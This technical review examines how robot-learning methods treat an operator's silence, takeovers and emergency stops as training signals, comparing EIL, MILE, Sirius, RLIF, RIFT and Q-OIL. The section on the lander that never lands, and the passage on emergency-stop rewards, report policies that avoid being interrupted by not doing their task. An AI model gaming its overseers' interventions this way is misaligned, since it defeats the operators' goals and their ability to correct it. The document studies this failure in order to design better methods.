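HG-DAgger discards the autonomous stretches because nobody showed the robot what to do there. But an operator was watching and could have taken over. Several methods treat the operator's silence as a label, assuming that an operator who doesn't intervene approves of what the robot is doing.

Treating the operator's silence as approval is attractive because it requires no extra effort from the operator and covers the states that corrections miss. But the assumption is sometimes wrong, and a log of who had control isn't enough to tell when it is.

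### What silence can mean

An operator may have at least five reasons for not intervening:

| Reason | What the autonomous steps contain | Effect of treating them as good |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Actions the operator accepts | The robot learns the right lesson |
| Tolerance | Flaws too small to be worth the effort of a takeover | The robot settles for the same standard |
| Inattention | Anything, including serious mistakes | Mistakes from any part of the episode count as good |
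| Delay | A mistake shortly before the takeover | The robot may repeat the mistake that led to the takeover |
| Hope of recovery | A mistake, then perhaps the robot's own recovery | The robot learns both |

People also mean different things by silence. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues studied people who teach by giving or withholding feedback, and found that some withheld it to indicate that an action was right or wrong.

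Suppose one trainer praises 80% of correct actions and says nothing about wrong ones, while another scolds 80% of wrong actions and says nothing about correct ones. If half of the learner's actions are correct, silence from the first trainer means an 83% chance that the action was wrong, and silence from the second means an 83% chance that it was right. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) criticize earlier methods for assuming that all trainers give feedback in the same way. Their algorithms take the trainer's strategy into account, which can make learning significantly faster.

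The meaning of one person's silence can also change over time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a strategy in which trainers praise a good action less and less as the learner adopts it. Late in training, silence from such a trainer would mean that the learner has mastered the action.

An operator in human-gated learning can interrupt the robot but can't praise it, much like a trainer who only scolds. This removes the worst ambiguity, whether silence means approval or disapproval, but operators still differ in how bad an action must be before they step in.

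### Three labels from one takeover

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method, EIL, based on a region G of "good enough" behavior. Like HG-DAgger's permitted set, G exists only in the operator's head. But it contains pairs of states and actions, so a car near a wall can be inside G if it steers away and outside G if it steers toward the wall. The operator leaves the robot alone while it stays in G, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as it leaves G, they take over and bring it back.

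The robot learns a score Q(s, a) for each action and chooses the action with the lowest score. The letter Q is slightly misleading, because the score doesn't estimate future success. It only has to put good and bad actions on the correct sides of a threshold B and rank the operator's actions first. Each recorded step gets one of three labels:

| Label | Which steps | What the score should satisfy | Loss |
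|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough | Autonomous steps, except the last few before a takeover | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Bad | The last few autonomous steps before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Intervention | The operator's steps | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

These are hinge losses, which are zero on the correct side of a boundary and grow in proportion to the distance on the wrong side. The total loss is the first two plus λ times the third. Spencer and colleagues use B = 0 and λ = 1. The method can also mark the operator's first few steps as bad, since the robot may already be in a bad situation when the operator takes over, but Spencer and colleagues didn't use this option with their skilled expert.

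Suppose a small car drives toward a wall for 50 steps, and the operator then takes over and steers for 12. If the last 15 autonomous steps count as bad, steps 1–35 are good enough, steps 36–50 are bad and steps 51–62 are interventions. Four of the steps might look like this:

| Step | Action | Label | Current scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Robot goes straight | Good enough | Straight −0.4 | 0 |
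| 30 | Robot goes straight | Good enough | Straight 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 45 | Robot goes straight | Bad | Straight −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 51 | Operator steers left | Intervention | Left 0.1, straight −0.2, right 0.5 | 0.3 |

Training lowers the score for going straight at step 30 and raises it at step 45. At step 51, it lowers the score for turning left relative to going straight. HG-DAgger would have used only the last 12 steps.

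The labels are accurate only if the cutoff is in the right place. If the car went wrong at step 42, six harmless steps count as bad. If it went wrong at step 30 and the operator reacted slowly, six mistaken steps count as good enough, and training reinforces them. Late takeovers probably help explain why every EIL drive ended early on Zhu and colleagues' delayed highway data.

Spencer and colleagues chose a cutoff of 15 steps because their car plans that far ahead (about three meters) and has usually been planning its way into a bad state for that long before reaching it. Their expert's reaction time was much shorter than that. The right cutoff could be quite different for another robot or operator.

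In the example of the car that drifts out of its lane, EIL with a suitable cutoff can label the states where HG-DAgger gets no labels. Those states are offsets 1 and 2, and a two-step cutoff marks holding an outward heading there as bad. If the only alternative is to turn back, the car learns to turn back. But a robot arm has thousands of possible movements, so ruling one out gives it little information about which of the others to choose.

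### What the guarantee covers

Spencer and colleagues give a small example of why corrections alone are not enough. A robot can go left or right at a first junction. Left leads to a second junction, where the expert always takes over and goes left. HG-DAgger's only data are these left turns at the second junction. A policy that goes left at both junctions fits those data perfectly but needs a rescue every time. EIL also labels the left turn at the first junction as "bad", so it can learn to go right there.

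The guarantee uses the same argument as DAgger's, which works for any suitable loss that the learner can calculate in the states its policy visits. In round i, that loss is

ℓ_i(θ) = average threshold loss on the policy's own steps + λ × average ranking loss on the operator's steps,

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the score. If the learner is no-regret, at least one of the policies from N rounds has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N in the states that arise when it drives. Again, ε_N is the average loss of the best single choice of parameters in hindsight, and γ_N is the average regret. If ε_N is 0.02 and γ_N has fallen to 0.01, some policy has a loss of at most 0.03.

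The result also holds for each loss separately. With only the threshold loss, a robot can learn to stay in the good-enough region even when the operator's only input is an emergency stop. HG-DAgger uses only the ranking loss, so its policy can become nearly as good as possible at imitating rescues but may be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them.

This improves on having no guarantee for the autonomous stretches, but the theorem only limits disagreement with the inferred labels. If the operator dozes through half the drives, the bound applies to a score that counts those drives as good enough. If slow or inconsistent takeovers make the labels contradict one another, ε_N stays large however long training continues.

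The theorem also does not guarantee that the robot can recover on its own, because the ranking loss covers only the states the operator passes through after a takeover.

The losses must also be convex in θ, which holds if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features but generally not if it is a neural network. The fast decline in regret that Spencer and colleagues cite requires the losses to be strongly convex. Hinge losses aren't strongly convex by themselves, but adding a small penalty on large parameters would make them so.

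The printed losses also have no margin, so a score equal to B for every action in every state has zero loss, even though it is the same for all actions. The usual remedy is to require scores to clear the threshold by some distance. With a margin of 1, a loss of 0.03 would also mean that at most 3% of the policy's steps have scores on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Driving results

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chooses among 64 short paths, scoring each by a few features such as curvature and distance from the nearest obstacle. It trained on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn, starting from very poor settings and one full demonstration.

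In simulation, a program acted as the expert and took over when its own score for the car's action passed a threshold. EIL made smaller errors than behavioral cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger on both stretches, both per expert label and per step of driving. A moderate threshold worked best. An expert that took over too readily used up labels and kept the car from reaching informative states, while one that rarely took over gave the car too little to learn from.

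These conditions were ideal for treating silence as approval because the program monitored the car constantly, responded without delay, and evaluated it using the same features the car was learning to weigh.

A person supervised the real car on the right turn:

| | Expert samples until collisions stopped | Total steps until collisions stopped | Jerkiness of final steering | Average distance from obstacles |
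|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as many steps as EIL and kept slightly further from obstacles, but EIL drove more smoothly. HG-DAgger's policy wove jerkily around the turn because it had learned mostly from sharp rescue maneuvers, whereas EIL had also learned from the calm driving between them.

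The expert had instructions to intervene as consistently as possible, judging both collision risk and jerkiness. When the expert didn't intervene, that was meant to indicate that the steering was acceptably smooth as well as safe, and EIL did improve on smoothness. An operator who cared only about collisions would have given it less information about smooth steering.

The third experiment removed that consistency. In a simulated racing game, the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so some bad states counted as good and some good ones as bad. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, then plateaued. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a novice operator might have a similar effect. Since HG-DAgger plateaued too, misreading silence as approval can't be the whole explanation.

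### MILE and the strength of the evidence

EIL gives every silent step outside the cutoff the same label. MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, instead starts from the probability that the operator would have intervened. Silence is strong evidence that the robot was behaving well when a takeover was likely, and weak evidence otherwise.

The model has three ingredients. The operator's own policy π_h gives the actions they would prefer. A mental model π̂ describes what they expect the robot to do, because people usually have to decide before they see the robot's next action. Finally, c is the effort of intervening. The operator compares their preferred action with what they expect from the robot:

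P(intervene | s) = average over a of Φ(average over a′ of [ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s)] − c).

The action a comes from π_h and a′ from π̂. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and makes this a probit model. The logarithms can replace the values of the actions because, if people choose actions with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is an action's value, the difference between two actions' log-probabilities equals the difference between their values. The software therefore needs no separate reward function.

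Take an operator who would go left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The robot is equally likely to do either, and the operator correctly anticipates which. The model then gives:

| Effort of intervening | Chance of silence if the robot goes left | Chance of silence if the robot goes right | Chance that a silent step was a left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (c = 1) | 86% | 19% | 82% |
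| High (c = 3) | 99.9% | 81% | 55% |

Silence raises the probability of a left turn from 50% to 82% when intervening is easy. When intervening takes a lot of effort, the operator lets most right turns pass too, so silence is hardly evidence.

During training, the robot's new policy replaces π_h, and a second network represents the mental model. One loss trains both networks together to predict when the operator did and didn't intervene. The other trains the policy to copy the operator's actions. In states where the operator didn't intervene, the policy therefore tends to assign more probability to what the operator apparently expected the robot to do.

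Korkmaz and Bıyık set c and the spread of the normal distribution by hand. For the real robot, they used 70 and 100, on a scale that depends on the policy's log-probabilities. In the formula, how strongly silence counts as approval depends on effort, but nobody measured how much effort the operators felt.

In simulation, MILE matched or beat HG-DAgger, RLIF, IWR and Sirius on Lunar Lander and three robot-arm tasks after 15 episodes. When retrained after every episode on two of the arm tasks, MILE reached the expert's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it. These tests favored MILE because the simulated operators used its own model to decide when to intervene, so the results show what the method can do if that model is right.

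In the real-robot test, which had a human operator, an arm had to put an octagonal block through a tight hole, starting from a policy that couldn't do it. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three episodes each, while HG-DAgger and the other imitation methods improved little. None of the methods had expert demonstrations to train on at this stage. In a simulated drawer task where the other imitation methods had expert demonstrations, they became competitive with MILE but leveled off near the expert's success rate.

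The user study tested the model itself, with ten people and the same arm. The model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always guessing that the person would not intervene, which is right on 60–70% of steps.

The model is Markovian, so it can't describe someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes people know what the robot will do. An operator who wrongly expects the robot to stop in time will stay silent, and MILE may count this silence as support for stopping even though the robot drove on. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge both limitations.

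### Giving silence less weight

A simpler approach is to keep the autonomous data but give it less weight. Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), does this by sorting steps into demonstrations, interventions, the 15 steps before each takeover, and ordinary autonomous steps. The 15 steps before a takeover get no weight. They span about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. Interventions get half of the total weight, demonstrations are weighted in proportion to their share of the data, and ordinary autonomous steps get the rest.

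Suppose the data consist of 2,000 demonstration steps, 1,000 intervention steps, 500 steps just before takeovers and 6,500 other autonomous steps. Sirius then weights each intervention step at 5, each demonstration step at 1 and each of the other autonomous steps at just under 0.5. It gives the steps just before takeovers zero weight, so the policy doesn't learn to copy them, whereas EIL trains the policy to avoid them.

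Over three rounds, Sirius beat IWR by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. IWR gives interventions the same weight as Sirius does but doesn't single out the steps before a takeover. Treating those steps like other autonomous steps lowered success on both simulated tasks. One person operated the robot on each task, so a two-second cutoff may not suit other operators.

A test with limited storage suggests that much of the silent data is redundant. Liu and colleagues kept only 500 episodes, which left 15% of the data on one task and 30% on the other. Discarding the episodes with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything, and better than discarding those with the most.

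*Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, CEILing, that lets the operator withdraw approval. Every autonomous step counts as good until the operator presses a button, and the steps after that have no effect on training until the operator presses it again. An operator who sees the robot going wrong but doesn't know how to fix it can therefore withhold approval.

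In a study with 12 people, each method started from ten demonstrations and trained for 100 episodes:

| Simulated task | HG-DAgger | IWR | CEILing | Steps marked as bad in CEILing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a microwave | 74% | 88% | 92% | 2% |
| Pushing a button | 80% | 92% | 94% | 1% |
| Taking the lid off a saucepan | 71% | 80% | 91% | 7% |
| Unplugging a charger | 66% | 81% | 90% | 5% |

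Keeping autonomous data, as IWR does and HG-DAgger does not, improved results by 9 to 15 percentage points. The button added another 2 to 11 points and helped most on the tasks where people used it most, though with only four tasks, that pattern is suggestive at best.

On a real robot, success averaged 77% across four tasks with HG-DAgger, 83% with IWR and 88.5% with CEILing. But approval wasn't enough by itself. In simulation, when people could only mark behavior as good or bad, success averaged 49%, compared with 38% for the ten demonstrations alone.

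Chisari and colleagues say the button also helps when people are tired or distracted. But it can help only after the person notices the problem, because the steps before they press it still count as good.

Smith and colleagues found autonomous data less useful on their real-world tasks. Ai and colleagues also found such data less useful, with their HG-DAgger policies outperforming Sirius. Steps where the operator does not intervene may be most useful when there is little other data, as in the study by Chisari and colleagues.

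### Letting values spread to unlabeled steps

Proxy Value Propagation, from Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, doesn't copy the autonomous steps directly. During an intervention, the policy keeps proposing actions, although the robot doesn't carry them out. The software assigns a value of +1 to the operator's action and −1 to the policy's proposal. Silent steps get no fixed value. Their values come from what follows, by a rule borrowed from reinforcement learning:

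Q(s, a) ← γ × (highest Q-value in the next state),

where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a step that leads to a +1 action three steps later gets a value of about 0.73.

This avoids treating every step without an intervention as good, but the values still don't reflect whether the robot needed the operator to step in. In the state where the operator took over, the best action is the operator's, with a value of +1. The step that led to that state can therefore also get a high value, even if it was the mistake that prompted the takeover.

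In a driving simulator, the method reached 86% success with the operator in control for 37% of the steps, compared with 47% success for IWR and 5% for HG-DAgger. Without the spreading rule, the method's success fell to 22%. In a second simulator, success dropped from 73% to 33% when Peng and colleagues left out the data from autonomous driving. These data seem to matter a great deal for the method, although the two runs also differed in the number of human steps, which may explain part of the drop.

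Peng and colleagues take a lack of intervention to mean that the robot's actions match the operator's preferences, and they assume that the operator is attentive throughout training. They also note that poor demonstrations damage learning. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) present a later version for real mobile robots in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. They still call uninterrupted actions "human-compatible", but object to EIL's carefully tuned cutoff. Their method outperformed EIL in simulation with fewer interventions, but the expert was a program that took over whenever it rated the policy's action as improbable, so this comparison didn't test inattention either.

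### Judging autonomous steps by their results

Amin and colleagues do not use silence as a label at all. A person records whether each episode succeeded, and the value function learns from those results, with a large penalty for failure. The software then asks whether the robot made more progress than expected over the next N steps:

advantage = V(N steps later) − V(now) − N,

where V is minus the predicted number of remaining steps. Suppose the robot has 100 steps to go. If it has 70 left after 20 steps, the advantage is −70 + 100 − 20 = +10. If it fumbles a shirt and has 110 left, the advantage is −110 + 100 − 20 = −30, whether or not the operator reacted.

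The policy trains on all of these steps, with a text input indicating whether each step's advantage was above the task's threshold. When the robot is performing the task, this input is always set to positive. The policy can therefore learn from its mistakes without treating them as examples to follow.

This handles several kinds of silence better than giving them all the same label. If the robot fumbles and the operator waits until it recovers, the fumble can score badly and the recovery well. An operator's tolerance of slow work also does less harm, because slow work scores worse than fast work even if nobody objects to it.

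Two of the experiments used no interventions. When folding T-shirts and shorts, the robot exceeded 90% success after one round of 300 attempts, and two rounds raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. On a stricter task that required the collar to face up, it reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts. No operator was there to approve or intervene, so anything the policy learned from those attempts came from their outcomes.

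However, a value function needs suitable data. Liu and colleagues tried a value-based method on the data from Sirius, and it did much worse than their fixed weights. The operator had rescued the robot whenever necessary, so every episode ended in success, and the value function may have had too little information to tell good steps from bad ones. Amin and colleagues also train on failures.

The value function can also fail to penalize bad actions. If a robot grips a cup too hard but finishes on time without breaking it, the outcome provides no evidence against the grip. Amin and colleagues don't assume an action was good just because the operator didn't intervene, but they do label every correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts, because they assume experts always correct well. In the *Q-OIL* study, where the operators weren't necessarily that skilled, many corrections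 scored no better than the robot's own actions.

### When silence is informative

Silence is evidence of good behavior only if bad behavior would probably have led to a takeover. The operator must have been watching, able to see the fault and able to act in time. For methods with a cutoff, the takeover must come while the mistake is still within the steps that the software treats as suspect.

The three conditions multiply. Suppose an operator is watching 90% of the time, recognizes 80% of the faults they could see, and reacts in time to 70% of those they recognize. They then catch d = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of the bad steps. If p is the share of steps that are bad and f is the chance of interrupting a good one, the share of bad steps among the silent ones is

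p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With p = 10% and f = 0, about 5% of the steps where the operator stays silent are bad, compared with 10% of all steps. If the camera view hides the fault, d is zero and the share stays at 10%, however attentive the operator is.

The quality of the policy matters as much as the operator's. In Wang and colleagues' shape-sorting experiment, the weak robot failed more often, and people also missed more of its failures. The published rates imply that about 1% of the competent robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with about 26% of the weak robot's. Silence is therefore least reliable early in training, when there are few corrections and methods that treat silence as approval depend on it most.

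A team could estimate d by planting faults, then give an operator's silent steps more weight if the operator catches nearly all the faults before the cutoff, and little or no weight otherwise. The estimate applies only to the kinds of fault the team planted, and operators who know they are being tested may watch more closely than usual.

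## Training a policy on the fact of being interrupted

Operators can often tell that a robot is making a mistake even when they can't do the task well themselves. An operator using a 3D mouse to control an arm, for example, may see that a peg is about to miss its hole but insert it clumsily after taking over. Copying that correction would make the robot clumsy too. Several methods therefore turn the takeover itself into a reward or penalty and train the policy by reinforcement learning.

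### A penalty for each takeover

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the robot a reward of −1 for the last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The robot receives no other reward for the task. The software stores all the steps, including the operator's, and trains on them with the usual update:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is 0.99.

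Suppose a car heads for a wall and the operator takes over after step 49. Going straight at step 49 gets a value of −1. The update passes most of that penalty back to earlier steps, so going straight at step 40 gets about −0.91. If turning at step 40 would have avoided the takeover, turning has a value of 0, and the policy learns to turn. If the car can no longer avoid a takeover by step 45, all actions at that step have similarly low values, and the policy has to change its earlier actions.

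Expert Intervention Learning needs someone to decide how many steps before a takeover count as bad. RLIF doesn't, but it needs enough experience to discover which earlier actions would have prevented the takeover. It uses the operator's steps only to learn what happens after other actions, not as behavior to copy.

### Operators who judge better than they act

To test this idea, Luo and colleagues simulated operators whose judgment was separate from their skill. One policy, which could be poor, supplied the corrections. A separate value function, Q_ref, decided when to intervene:

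P(intervene) = β if Q_ref(s, operator's action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

With β = 0.95, this operator nearly always steps in when the robot's action is worse than their own by more than δ, and occasionally steps in for no reason. For comparison, another simulated operator intervened at random.

The table averages results over operators of three skill levels. Scores for the pen task, in which a robot hand rotates a pen, are success rates. For the two simulated walking and hopping robots, 100 is the score of a strong reference policy.

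| Method and timing of interventions | Pen | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, when the actions differ enough | 54.0 | 36.8 | 48.7 |
| HG-DAgger, at random | 37.7 | 67.4 | 51.3 |
| RLIF, when Q_ref shows a large enough gap | 77.8 | 103.8 | 108.5 |
| RLIF, at random | 35.1 | 67.1 | 90.9 |

RLIF's advantage was largest with unskilled operators. With an operator who scored only about 20 on the walker task, RLIF reached 102.9 and HG-DAgger 11.9. But the operators supervising RLIF had a value function to guide when they intervened, while HG-DAgger's operators only compared actions. When interventions were random for both methods, they did about equally well on the pen and walker tasks.

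On the hopper, RLIF scored 90.9 even with random interventions, which did not depend on how well the robot was doing. This may be because training began with 50 expert runs in which every reward was 0. The robot's own runs contained penalties, so behavior like the expert's would have looked better even though the penalties were random.

Another test on the walker varied the quality of Q_ref. With the least skilled operator, the score was 102.9 when Q_ref came from a strong policy but 33.6 when it came from a very weak one. With a highly skilled operator and the weak Q_ref, the score averaged 78.9, though results varied widely between runs. RLIF can therefore make up for poor corrections when the operator's timing is good, but depends heavily on that timing.

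The theory supports this. Let V* be the highest achievable total reward on the real task, V_ref the total for the policy behind the operator's judgment, and V_exp the total for the operator's own actions. If a policy maximizes RLIF's reward, its shortfall from V* is at most

min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ),

where ε measures how often it disagrees with the reference policy or the operator, whichever is more often. The bound that Luo and colleagues give for DAgger has V* − V_exp in place of the minimum. Suppose the three totals are 100, 95 and 40, with δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. RLIF's shortfall is then at most 10, compared with 65 for DAgger.

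A lower limit on the shortfall doesn't prove that RLIF will do better in practice. The DAgger bound comes from the same proof, with the operator's own policy as the reference, so it describes RLIF with a less capable judge rather than DAgger's supervised training. More importantly, the proof assumes that in every state the operator will probably interrupt any action more than δ worse than the reference policy's.

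On a real arm with a human operator, RLIF learned two tasks, starting from five imperfect demonstrations of each. After six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes, it fitted a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimeters of tolerance in all 20 trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth with 95% success. In 2023, this was good evidence that a person's interruptions could guide reinforcement learning on a real robot, at least in episodes of five seconds or less.

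### The lander that never lands

A policy can also avoid interruptions by never completing its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show this with a simulated spacecraft that is supposed to land. The operator intervenes only if the craft descends too fast near the ground. The policy trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so the operator had no reason to intervene, but the craft never landed.

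To see why, suppose the lander has only three behaviors: landing gently, hovering and diving. Any policy is a mixture of the three, so the possible policies form a triangle with one behavior at each corner. The operator interrupts only dives, so no mixture of landing and hovering is ever interrupted. These mixtures form one edge of the triangle, which runs from a policy that always lands to one that always hovers and so never lands.

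If the operator also interrupts hovering, only the landing corner is left. Avoiding interruptions then means doing the task.

The general argument replaces the triangle with a shape in many dimensions. Each point in it records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting slightly less. The expected amount of interruption is

I(d) = sum over all s and a of d(s, a) × φ(s, a),

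where d(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, and φ(s, a) is the chance that the operator interrupts it. Because I is a weighted sum, the points where it is lowest form a face of the shape, which may be a single corner, an edge or something larger.

Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an operator's interruptions are by the largest difference in true task reward between any two policies on this face. If the operator interrupts every action except the best one, the face is a single point. If the operator interrupts only one action in one state, the face contains a huge range of policies, most of them probably useless.

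RLIF has no good way to choose among policies that avoid interruption. Its learning algorithm adds a small reward for randomness, so in theory it picks the most random of them. This problem may not arise if the operator dislikes idling. In the real peg task, the operator intervened whenever the robot seemed to be performing poorly, so hovering above the hole would probably have led to a takeover.

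### Staying close to the starting policy

To choose a better point on the face, Pronovost and colleagues propose RIFT, which uses the policy the robot had before this training, π_0. It maximizes the expected sum over time of

γ^t × [−φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π ‖ π_0)].

KL measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from those of π_0, and ω sets how heavily that change is penalized. With a small ω, RIFT searches for a policy that avoids interruptions but otherwise changes as little as possible.

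Suppose the lander chooses once per flight, and π_0 lands 60% of the time, hovers 10% and dives 30%. As ω approaches zero, RIFT removes the dives and keeps the ratio of landing to hovering, which gives 86% landing and 14% hovering. In the same idealized case, RLIF would land and hover equally often. But if π_0 lands 5% of the time and hovers 60%, RIFT lands only 8% of the time, which is worse than RLIF's even split. RIFT therefore depends on a starting policy that already encodes something useful about the task.

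The improvement lemma is that the best policy under RIFT's objective has no more expected interruption than π_0, and strictly less unless π_0 is already at the minimum. The first part follows because the best policy must score at least as well as π_0. The objective penalizes moving away from π_0, so a new policy can only make up for that penalty by reducing interruptions.

The lemma does not show that the robot gets better at the task. Suppose π_0 makes fast but safe landings 60% of the time and hovers the rest, and a nervous operator interrupts every fast landing. RIFT can then eliminate interruptions by training the policy to always hover, but the robot then never lands. More generally, Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the face contains more than one point, no rule for choosing among them is best for every task.

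RIFT nevertheless did better than RLIF in simulation. The default operator compared the robot's action with an optimal one and interrupted if the loss in value exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold weakened the signal. RLIF worked well with strong signals but got worse as they weakened, while RIFT improved its starting policies across the range. The difference was largest with weak signals and a good starting policy, as the theory predicts.

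RIFT also tolerated unreliable operators in the landing task:

| Simulated operator | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupts without delay | 62% | 99% |
| Interrupts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for an interruption | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of those steps | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly interrupts about 90% of good flights | 67% | 91% |
| Wrongly interrupts about 99% of good flights | 59% | 61% |

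Part of this robustness probably comes from the starting policy, whose knowledge of the task doesn't depend on the operator. In a separate test that supports this explanation, Pronovost and colleagues trained a starting policy on only the interruption signal. The policy succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully improve it.

An emergency stop ends the episode, but RIFT estimates the reward that would have followed and includes it in the update. If the update instead assumes that no reward would have followed, the robot loses all its future reward at each interruption, and this loss can outweigh the preference for staying near π_0. Under that assumption, the policy learned to avoid interruptions even with the penalty for them set to zero, and its success rate collapsed.

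All of these operators were simulated and could only press an emergency stop. In the original RLIF, the operator can take over and show the robot a way through that avoids interruption. RLIF lacked that information here, so it may do better in ordinary human-gated training than it did on the lander.

### Adding a reward for the task

If success is easy to detect, a more direct remedy is to reward it. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives 10 points for completing the task and subtracts 0.05 at every other step. Ignoring discounting, a robot that hovers for 200 steps loses 10 points, as many as it would gain by succeeding.

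*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward of 10 for success with a penalty of 1 before each takeover. It also addresses inconsistency in when operators take over. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. At ten steps a second, the penalty could therefore shift by more than 30 steps from one viewing to another.

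GAINS predicts a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average, then chooses an action whose bad outcomes are relatively mild. In its simulated tests, people chose when to intervene, but trained policies supplied the corrections. On a box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, a 44% improvement over RLIF. On a real robot, RLIF did poorly at inserting a USB plug. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the operator couldn't see the plug well enough to intervene accurately and on time.

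### A bonus for the operator's corrections

The Q-OIL algorithm adds a bonus to the task reward for each action the operator takes after a takeover. The bonus encourages the policy to explore similar actions, but the team kept it small because their human study found that many corrections were poor.

As with Proxy Value Propagation, rewarding the operator's actions can make the mistake before the takeover look good. Suppose a robot carrying a can could either continue normally, which has a value of 0.60, or move carelessly and drop the can. After the drop, the expected task reward is 0.50. The operator then takes over for 20 steps, each of which earns a bonus of 0.025.

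With a single value estimate, those bonuses add about 0.46 to the value of the dropped-can state once the policy has learned to favor the operator's actions, raising it to 0.96. The update passes this value back to the movement that dropped the can, raising that movement's value to about 0.95, compared with 0.60 for carrying on normally.

Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two value estimates:

Q_task(s, a) ← task reward + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

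Q_opt(s, a) ← task reward + bonus + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy chooses actions using Q_opt. Both updates use Q_task to estimate future value, so the bonus raises the value of the operator's action but not of the steps that led to it. Dropping the can now scores 0.99 × 0.50, or about 0.50, so carrying on normally is better. If the can does fall, the bonus slightly raises the score of the operator's first action. The policy also trains lightly on copying the operator's actions.

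In simulation, Q-OIL's success rate was stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5. With a single value estimate, performance fell as the bonus grew. According to *Q-OIL*, the bonus should fade automatically because interventions make up a smaller share of the data as the robot improves. But fading takes time, and the bonus can still favor a poor correction in a state where the operator often intervened.

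In the team's comparison of six algorithms under four human operators, Q-OIL had the highest success rate on both tasks, lifting a block and moving a can. HG-DAgger made some progress but relied too much on copying poor corrections. Both RLIF and HIL failed to learn. HIL uses the task reward and the operator's actions without a bonus. The comparison with RLIF isn't entirely even, since RLIF's original design has no task reward. With perfect simulated operators, HG-DAgger was competitive, so Q-OIL's advantage depends partly on the corrections being imperfect.

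On three tasks with a real arm, including unbuttoning a shirt, Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher than those of other reinforcement learning methods, with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised this training. The team then used the algorithm to learn small corrections to a pretrained VLA on two harder tasks for a two-armed robot:

| | Without the bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket: success | 0% | 50% |
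| The same task: share of training steps under operator control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube: success | 30% | 70% |
| The same task: share of training steps under operator control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

BC+RL is the same algorithm without the bonus, so comparing the two is a useful test of the bonus. The backpack result, from 30 trials per method, is unlikely to be due to chance in testing, but the coffee result, from only ten, could be. The team also seems to have trained each method only once per task, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with retraining. The comparison did not include HG-DAgger or RLIF.

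### Penalizing one step and rewarding the next

RLIF penalizes the robot's action before a takeover, while Q-OIL rewards the operator's actions after it. The penalty and the reward don't conflict because they apply to different actions.

The two signals conflict only if the bonus spreads to earlier steps. In the example with the can, a penalty of 0.05 for the last step before the takeover would not cancel the 0.45 that a single value estimate passes back to it. Spreading the penalty backward helps because the earlier steps led to the mistake, but the bonus shouldn't spread, because it would reward those same steps for leading to the rescue.

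*Res-HIL* combines the two ideas without a bonus. The policy pretrained from demonstrations stays fixed, and a second network learns a correction to add to each of its actions. With the published settings, the last three steps before a takeover lose 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 points, while success earns 10. Only the first two interventions in an episode count, which keeps the penalties from outweighing the task reward. After the takeover, the second network learns to copy the difference between the operator's action and the fixed policy's. This imitation adds no reward for the value function to pass back to earlier steps.

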